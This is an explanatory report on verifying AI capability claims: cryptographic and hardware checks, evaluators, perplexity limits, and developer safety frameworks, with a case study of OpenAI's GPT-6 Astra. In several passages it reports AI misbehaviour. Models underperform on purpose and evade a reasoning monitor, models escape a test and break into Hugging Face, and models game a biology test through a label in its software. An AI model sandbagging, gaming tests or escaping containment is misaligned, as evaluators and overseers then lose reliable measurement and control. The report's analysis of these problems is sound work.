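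Bank stress tests are the closest of these cases to disclosure to a rival, because the investors whom the regulator wants to reassure could also destroy the bank. But a passing result does not help them do so, give an opponent a reason to start a crash programme, or reveal that a new technology is feasible. These studies can therefore show how people respond to a coarse signal, but they offer almost no evidence on how much a rival learns from one.

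The certifiers also had advantages that an AI evaluator may lack. Health inspectors and bank regulators have a legal right to enter and examine firms, and they repeat the same tests on many similar ones. A state has no legal right to inspect a rival state's AI system, and it cannot buy an unreleased system to measure. A coarse statement about such a system can therefore hide much more than an Energy Star label does, but it is much harder to check.

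## Technical checks that a model is above or below a line

In the running example, the rival won't concede if it thinks there is more than about an 18 percent chance that the sender controls the report. A sender facing that much suspicion needs a check that doesn't require the rival to trust it. Several such checks exist, at least as prototypes, but they are much better at showing that a model is above a line than that it is below one.

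### Why weakness is harder to prove than strength

A developer can show that its model is above a line by letting the receiver choose a hard task and watch the model do it. The receiver has to rule out tricks such as a hidden team of human experts or a model that has already seen the answers. A new task with a short deadline makes both tricks difficult, and one success is then enough to show that the model is above the line.

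However many tests a model fails, it may still be above the line, because the examiner may have elicited its abilities poorly. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, pointed out that users have far more time than an evaluator and can apply techniques invented later, so they may find dangerous abilities that an evaluator with shallow access missed. A model may also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

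Suppose a model is equally likely to be above or below a line. If it is above, it passes a test 80 percent of the time, and if it is below, it never passes. A pass therefore shows that the model is above the line, but after one fail there is still a one-in-six chance that it is. After three independent fails, that chance is under 1 percent. But if one in ten models above the line would fail every test, because the developer or the model itself deliberately hides the capability, the chance stays above 9 percent however many tests the examiner runs.

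Tests also stop being useful as upper bounds once models pass them. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that AI companies justify releasing their models partly by citing upper bounds on risk, and it suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved yet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

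Inspectors could instead try to set a loose bound on capability by checking what went into a model, since a state without enough chips cannot complete a very large training run. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He added that people often overestimate the figure. A rival that infers capability from computing power alone could therefore underestimate a developer by a wide margin.

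### Inspecting a warhead without seeing inside it

Arms-control experts have worked for decades on a similar problem. Inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but the owner won't let them see the design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a solution called an information barrier.

The parties first agree on a few attributes that weapon material should have, such as the presence of plutonium, an isotopic mix typical of weapons, and a mass above some threshold. The owner then places the container next to radiation detectors. The raw readings would reveal design secrets, so the detectors send them straight to a computer in a shielded housing, which compares them with the agreed thresholds. The computer shows only a green or red light for each attribute.

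The mass light shows whether the mass is above a threshold. Setting that threshold low helps protect the design, but it also weakens the claim, because a plain lump of plutonium would pass too.

Neither side can easily trust the box, because the inspectors worry that it always shows green and the owner worries that it secretly records the readings. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. They can also test the chosen box on samples whose contents both sides know. But the owner will not let them open that box once it has measured a real warhead.

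In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without recording secret information about it. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method compares the tested item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile.

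The comparison uses a beam of neutrons and a grid of detectors that count the neutrons passing through the object. Suppose 1,000 neutrons head for each detector, and the genuine warhead lets 300 through to one of them. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads that detector with a count of 700 and loads the others in the same way, so that the preloaded counts form a negative of the warhead's image. If the tested item matches the genuine warhead, every detector ends up at about 1,000, and the inspectors see a uniform picture that they could have predicted without the measurement. If the item differs, the picture is uneven.

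An owner with a fake warhead might instead load the detectors with a negative of the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the tested item. If one set holds a negative of the fake and the other holds a negative of the real warhead, the owner has an even chance of being caught in each round and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten rounds.

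The random scatter in the counts could also leak information. If the owner loaded exactly 700 every time, the totals would vary only as much as a count of 300 does, by about 17, and an inspector who saw enough totals could infer the 300. The preloaded counts therefore need random variation of their own, so that the totals vary as a count of 1,000 would, by about 32.

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built a version using detectors in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into visible bubbles. The detectors have no electronics for either side to tamper with. In tests on metal cubes, not a warhead, the system showed whether two arrangements were the same without revealing what the arrangement was.

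Both methods examine an object that the owner chooses to present, and neither can show that the owner has no others. This limit matters more for AI than for warheads, because a state can copy or hide a model far more easily.

Nuclear weapons may also be an unusually favorable case. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few other uses, so states could accept intensive inspections without exposing much else. States almost never reached agreements on technologies that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. AI models seem to belong in this second group. An information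 barrier could limit what inspectors learn about an AI system, but it wouldn't help them find undeclared systems.

### Proving a score without showing the model

Cryptographers can produce zero-knowledge proofs about software as well as physical objects. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes that a developer publish a test result with a proof that a particular model produced it. The proof includes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. A customer can later ask for the same kind of proof with an answer and check that the hash matches, while the weights stay secret.

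A valid proof of this kind could still mislead if the developer had trained the model on the test texts. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by fixing the order of events. The auditor first chooses what to measure and what range of results to accept. The developer then sends a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The auditor reveals the test texts only after receiving this commitment. The developer then runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produced the reported result.

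By default, the result measures how well the model predicts the texts. For a text of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), producing the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations of the model, so a complete proof would take longer. Even at the measured rate, producing a proof for a million tokens would take about three days for the 13-billion-parameter model. That may be acceptable for a sample of text, but a test in which a model works on a long hacking task can use many millions of tokens.

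Proving how a developer trained its model would be much slower still. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network.

The method reveals more than a yes or no. The auditor has to know the model's architecture, which a leading developer would probably want to hide from competitors. The auditor also sees the exact result, because it is part of the statement that the developer proves. The acceptable range affects only the auditor's decision. To disclose only a yes or no about the result, the developer would need to keep the number sealed and prove only that it falls within the range. Cryptographic proofs of that kind already exist. The developer also sees the auditor's texts, so the auditor can't reuse them on a later model.

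The receiver can verify the calculation but must trust that the developer committed to the right model. A claim to be above a line needs only one model that passes, so this trust matters mainly for claims to be below it, where the developer could commit to a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere.

### Testing inside sealed hardware

Another approach needs less computation because it relies on special hardware instead of mathematics. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the test in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or change. Before sending anything, the developer and the auditor each check a signed statement from the chip, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside. The developer then sends its model and the auditor sends its test, both encrypted. Neither sees what the other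 sent. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result, and signs it together with hashes of the model and the test.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's enclaves with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit into memory. The table compares the compressed model in an enclave with an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for running such models.

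| | Compressed model in the enclave | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Testing in the enclave cost about 48 times as much, mostly because Amazon's enclaves ran on CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect this to fall to roughly five times with GPUs that support enclaves. In 2025, however, these enclaves could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require. If a compressed model passes, that is strong evidence that the full model would too, but if it fails by a few points, the full model might have passed.

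The agreed software could release only a pass or fail result, which would make the enclave an information barrier for AI. The parties would still have to limit the number of tests, because a rival that could request ten, moving the line each time based on the previous result, could locate a score to within a thousandth of the scale.

Everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This reduces the chance of a faked result, but it also makes a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model or the test. Two rival states might each trust only chips made at home. The state whose model is being tested would then have to load its most valuable model into its rival's hardware, and would surely refuse.

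### Publishing a hash now and the evidence later

A developer can also use a hash to prove later that it made a claim by a certain date, without revealing the claim at the time. It writes down the claim and the evidence, computes the hash of the document, and publishes only the hash. When it later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed since. Scientists once used anagrams for this. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and revealed the solution two years later.

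The document should include a long random number. Without one, a rival that suspected the document contained only a score from 0 to 100 could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

Publishing a hash first suits evidence that is dangerous now but will be harmless later. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, its developer can publish a hash of the flaw's description, then release the description once users have installed a fix. This shows that the developer knew about a real flaw when it published the hash, but not that a model found the flaw, since human researchers could have written the same description.

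A hash proves nothing until the developer reveals the document behind it, because anyone can publish the hash of a blank page. Bluffing is riskier if the developer has promised to reveal the document by a certain date, but the hash is still of little use to a rival that must decide before then.

Hashes are more useful for showing that a developer didn't change its test plan or pass mark to fit the result. The developer shares a hash of both before the test and reveals the document afterward, so the receiver can check that they match. A developer could cheat by hashing ten different plans and revealing only the one that turned out best, so the receiver should count the hashes and expect to see the document behind each one.

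Hashing even the largest models takes negligible compute. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes about half an hour. The hash reveals only that the developer has something to keep for later and when the developer had it.

### Evaluators that see more than they publish

So far, developers have mostly relied on outside evaluators to check their leading models. Unlike the other methods, outside evaluation works for a model of any size and leaves room for judgment about ambiguous results. But the receiver has to trust that the evaluator is competent and independent, and that the developer gave it enough access.

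METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how coarse the published result can be. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

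METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust, which a simple pass result would not show. But they can't weigh the withheld evidence themselves, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

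The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, also tests models before and after release. Limited access has been a weakness of such outside testing. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred in 2024, from what Anthropic did not say, that the institute had only shallow access to the model of that name. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

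In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to embedding evaluators from several organizations and giving them access similar to that of its own risk teams. Deeper access makes a finding that a model is below a line more believable, because the evaluators can work on elicitation and look for stronger models that the company has not declared. It also increases the number of people who could leak confidential information.

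A customer or a regulator may well accept such an evaluator, but two rival states would struggle to agree on one, as they would on any certifier. A jointly staffed team might be more acceptable, but each side would then have to admit the other's experts.

### Perplexity as a common scale

A check can confirm that a model is above or below a line only if the parties agree on what to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

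If a model gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead. Pachocki's figures describe models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict a huge amount of text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward models for solving problems and behaving as intended.

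Under a proposal that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed on 30 November, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

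Perplexity has several advantages as a scale. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many tests have become too easy for the best models, while perplexity has remained a good measure of progress. An examiner can measure it without clever prompts or tools. Liang and colleagues' proof can also certify a model's perplexity on text that the developer has not seen.

Comparing scores across developers is harder. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The first has an average loss of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4, and the second has an average loss of 2.5 and a perplexity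 of 12.2, although they predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but not the effect of training data that resembles the test.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan praises loss as a research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

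First, loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*'s reading of OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models.

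Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how it trains the model. A limit requires each developer to show that its model is no better than a certain level, so it raises the old difficulty of proving that a model is weak. Liang and colleagues' proof would not help, because it would certify the worsened loss as accurate. It could expose a developer that exaggerated its model's ability to predict text, but no developer would have a reason to exaggerate under a shared limit.

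The third objection is that, in Kaplan's view, developers would respond to such a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. The limit would not restrict this stage of training, which may be more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

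Pachocki acknowledges that publishing perplexity also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but accepts this for the sake of shared safety measures. Anthropic's figures included three unreleased models, as 机器之心 noticed at once. A developer could reveal less by proving only which side of a common limit its model was on, but outsiders would then find it harder to notice if the model's score barely moved while its other abilities improved.

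Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements are closer to what a regulator or a rival wants to know, but they are much harder to certify without trusting an evaluator, since the first two depend on elicitation and the third requires access to the developer's research.

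## What AI developers have declared about crossing risk thresholds

Since May 2025, several AI developers have said publicly that a model had crossed, or might have crossed, a threshold in the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a published policy that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and states what precautions the company will take when a model reaches each threshold. These declarations are the closest real counterparts to the pass-or-fail reports in the running example, although their stated purpose is to trigger precautions, not to win a concession.

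### How the frameworks define their levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in real operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
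| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

Under its policy, OpenAI can release a model rated High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards would have to be.

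OpenAI's leadership decides a model's level based on test scores and other evidence. The company sets a pass mark for each automated test in advance. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get the most out of the model. Top leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation. Because this process relies on judgment, two careful committees could interpret the same scores differently.

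The safety levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describe the protections applied to a model, not the model itself. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a standard of security and misuse protection meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic must apply it when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one.

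Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels", so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level itself. This places the model's capability between two thresholds, and knowing that it is below the upper one could reassure a worried rival.

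### The declarations before Astra

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" those protections. It had ruled out the need for a higher standard, and it reserved the right to loosen the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the protections, but that the company expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

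The protections were narrow but expensive to build. Extra AI systems screened conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held them, which would slow down anyone trying to steal such a large file.

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology." It added that its best model at the time, o3, was still below that level. A month later it released ChatGPT Agent, which it classed as High without definitive evidence. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, cited this as good practice for the industry.

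Cybersecurity followed the same course. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model it released in November 2025, put the model below High but predicted that models would cross the line "in the near future" (OpenAI expected the rapid growth in capability to continue). On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that area. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company lacked definitive evidence that the model reached High, but "we cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough". In March it extended the same safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as OpenAI reported in that model's system card. (A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a model.)

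Before its February decision, OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It tested each skill with a separate benchmark and set a pass mark for each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87 percent on CVE-Bench, the benchmark for that skill. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. A model can therefore receive a new label after a very small change in score, and people who see only the label cannot tell how small the change was.

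In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It argued in the revised policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking capabilities, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their own software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards, and its product head, Dianne Penn, called that release "deliberately more conservative".

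The restriction on access to Mythos Preview was itself a signal, since a company gives up sales by keeping its best model from most customers. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not determine how much better the model was at finding them. The review therefore only partly supports reading the restriction as proof of a general leap in hacking ability.

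### The Astra case

OpenAI made an announcement about its model Astra on 7 August 2026, having concluded the night before that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities under our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI repeated the framework's definition of Critical and said it was responding by pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, monitoring every use of the model that involved tools, and arranging for government agencies and AI safety organizations to test it.

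In July, before the announcement, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff were expected to stop an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false.

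On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." It had restarted the large training run four days earlier, and it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and called it the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

The September documents included detailed test results as well as a label. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model got full marks on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different one it had memorized. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public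 after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how software operates without its source code (best of four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking out of software like that used to contain OpenAI's models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

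OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several previously unknown flaws to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI did not name some of the vulnerable software while the makers worked on fixes.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, customers could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but not for creating exploits. A small group of testers had broader access, and OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, a programme for defenders. In a test of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

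The system card was far more useful to a competitor than the word "Critical", because it gave scores, test designs and the relative number of tokens Astra needed. Only the August message was coarse in the sense used by the theory, and it was coarse because OpenAI did not yet know the answer. Once OpenAI knew, it published most of its results. The case therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a sender knows its exact capability and deliberately reports only a band.

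### "Cannot rule out" as a middle band

For each threshold, OpenAI in effect says that a model is below it, that the model meets it, or that the company cannot rule out that the model is above it. This last statement describes the company's uncertainty as much as the model's ability.

Suppose outsiders initially think a developer's estimate of the chance that its model has crossed a risk threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The developer says "below" if its estimate is under 10 percent, "meets" if it is at least 90 percent, and "cannot rule out" if it is in between. Outsiders who hear "cannot rule out" should put the chance at 50 percent, and those who hear "meets" should put it at 95 percent. If the developer used one label for both, they should put it at 55 percent. Merging the labels would therefore raise outsiders' estimate only slightly when the developer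 is unsure, but lower it by 40 percentage points when the developer is nearly certain.

OpenAI's technical documents distinguish between models that have reached a risk threshold and models that might have, but its other statements have not always done so. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), while the company's own announcement said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Reporters can also omit this uncertainty. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) wrote on 18 August that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI's post that day said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and the company did not make the determination until two weeks later.

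A model can also land in the middle band because its developer's tests are too easy. OpenAI said in February that passing all three of its cyber benchmarks was necessary for High but not sufficient, since none of them included an alert defender or a realistic, cluttered network. A model that has become too capable for such tests to measure lands in the middle band even if it is still below the threshold. If tests don't keep up with models, more releases will get a precautionary label, and the label will become less informative.

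The message is still useful to anyone who has to prepare for the worst. For a hospital deciding whether to speed up its software updates, a fair chance that Astra is Critical may be reason enough. But in the running example, a rival state decides whether to concede something based on its average estimate, and the middle band may leave that estimate too low for it to concede.

Developers also use their frameworks to declare that a model is below a threshold, and these claims deserve more doubt. OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical in biology because it fell short on all four tests for Critical. On one, predicting whether altered viruses will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.6. OpenAI set several of these cutoffs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and concedes that choosing them is difficult. A model could also score below a threshold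 by deliberately underperforming. When researchers told Astra to answer questions wrongly and evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the wrong answers on one test, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra underperforming in secret.

### What the label costs and what it earns

A developer's declaration that its model is dangerous is more believable if a developer with a harmless model would not gain by making it. Suppose the safeguards that come with the declaration cost $8 million. If the model is dangerous, they also prevent $6 million in lawsuits and accidents, so their net cost is $2 million. If the model is harmless, they prevent nothing, and the net cost is the full $8 million. If the declaration brings in $5 million through publicity and sales, only the developer with the dangerous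 model gains by making it. If it brings in $9 million, both developers gain, and the audience can't learn from the declaration which kind of model a developer has. The declaration is informative when it brings in between $2 million and $8 million.

By this standard, Astra's label required substantial sacrifices from OpenAI, which gave up weeks of training on its main models, paid for monitoring, and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the limits would also block some companies and agencies from work on their own defenses. A developer that only wanted to look impressive could have published the scores without making these sacrifices.

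But the label was not the only reason for the new security work and the two-week pause. OpenAI had to rebuild its security after the Hugging Face break-in anyway, and it later said the pause began with that incident. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. A company also benefits from being seen to take care after an embarrassing failure. Announcing that its next model was too powerful to rush could help OpenAI look careful while also advertising the model.

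The commercial setting gives some weight to the charge that these ratings are marketing. Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code* described GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model with a High cyber label, as the latest move in a profitable contest with Anthropic over programming tools. A danger rating in cybersecurity is close to a product description, because defenders would pay for the ability to find unknown flaws. On 5 November 2026, two months after the Critical rating, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Safety* news lists as "advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents". A Critical label in biology would be harder to explain as advertising because it would have no comparable market.

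### Outside checks on the Critical rating

When OpenAI released Astra, outsiders had confirmed only parts of the company's case. Irregular, a security company, had done some of the cyber testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit, had tested the model's biological knowledge and found that it set records on some tests and did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on others. The UK AI Security Institute had looked at whether monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, but had too little time for the more realistic tests it wanted. The system card contains no rating by the institute of Astra's hacking ability.

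On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network. The testers had hardened it and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, typically needed $168 worth of computing. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

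This is strong evidence because the institute chose the target and does not sell the model. It bears most directly on the second part of the definition of Critical, an end-to-end attack on hardened targets from a general goal. But the test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the testers had intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. That is appropriate for measuring a model's capabilities, but the result doesn't show what a customer could do with it.

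The evidence for the first part of the definition, unknown flaws in "many" hardened real-world systems, comes more from OpenAI's own work. OpenAI's September announcement described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, in addition to the two new flaws found during the benchmark. The companies that maintain the software can confirm that such flaws are real, but OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many."

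The evidence makes it very unlikely that Astra's rating was only marketing, though marketing more plausibly explains how prominently OpenAI announced it. But between August and December, anyone deciding how to respond had to rely mainly on OpenAI's word and on what it was visibly giving up. The institute's result also adds little support for OpenAI's other ratings, because a company that was right about its first Critical model could still be too quick or too slow to call a model High.

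### Who writes the scale

OpenAI published its definition of Critical in April 2025 and used the same words for Astra 16 months later, so its framework looks like the commitment that the persuasion models assume. But the company wrote the definition, decides when an AI model meets it, and can change the definition or the consequences of meeting it.

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped the Low and Medium risk levels because they had played no part in its decisions. It also stopped tracking persuasion, which it planned to handle through its usage rules, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Each change may have been sensible, but an outsider comparing labels across versions has to check whether the model or the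 scale has changed.

The tests change faster than the threshold definitions. For Astra, OpenAI replaced two cyber benchmarks it had used to assess High, because they had become too easy for the best models. It also retired two of its three biology tests for Critical. In one, models had to choose which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test's software that included the words "single_true". Replacing a test with such a flaw is good practice, but outsiders cannot compare Astra with earlier models on the two retired cyber benchmarks.

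OpenAI's framework said that the company expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused the work that failed its new security rules, continued the rest, and published a description of its safeguards two days before the release. Whether that counts as a halt depends on how much of the development one thinks had to stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company considered the framework out of date for the systems it was now building.

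Whatever replaces capability thresholds seems likely to depend less on labels. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's capability level. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These rules may protect people better than a capability threshold, but they give outsiders less information, because a company can pass every review without announcing its model's capability level.

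OpenAI's highest level, Critical, has already begun to convey less detail. Both Astra models now share it, although GPT-6.2 Astra is newer and may be stronger. Lyu and colleagues' argument about fixed thresholds applies here, since every leading OpenAI model from now on may have the same cyber rating unless the company adds a higher level.

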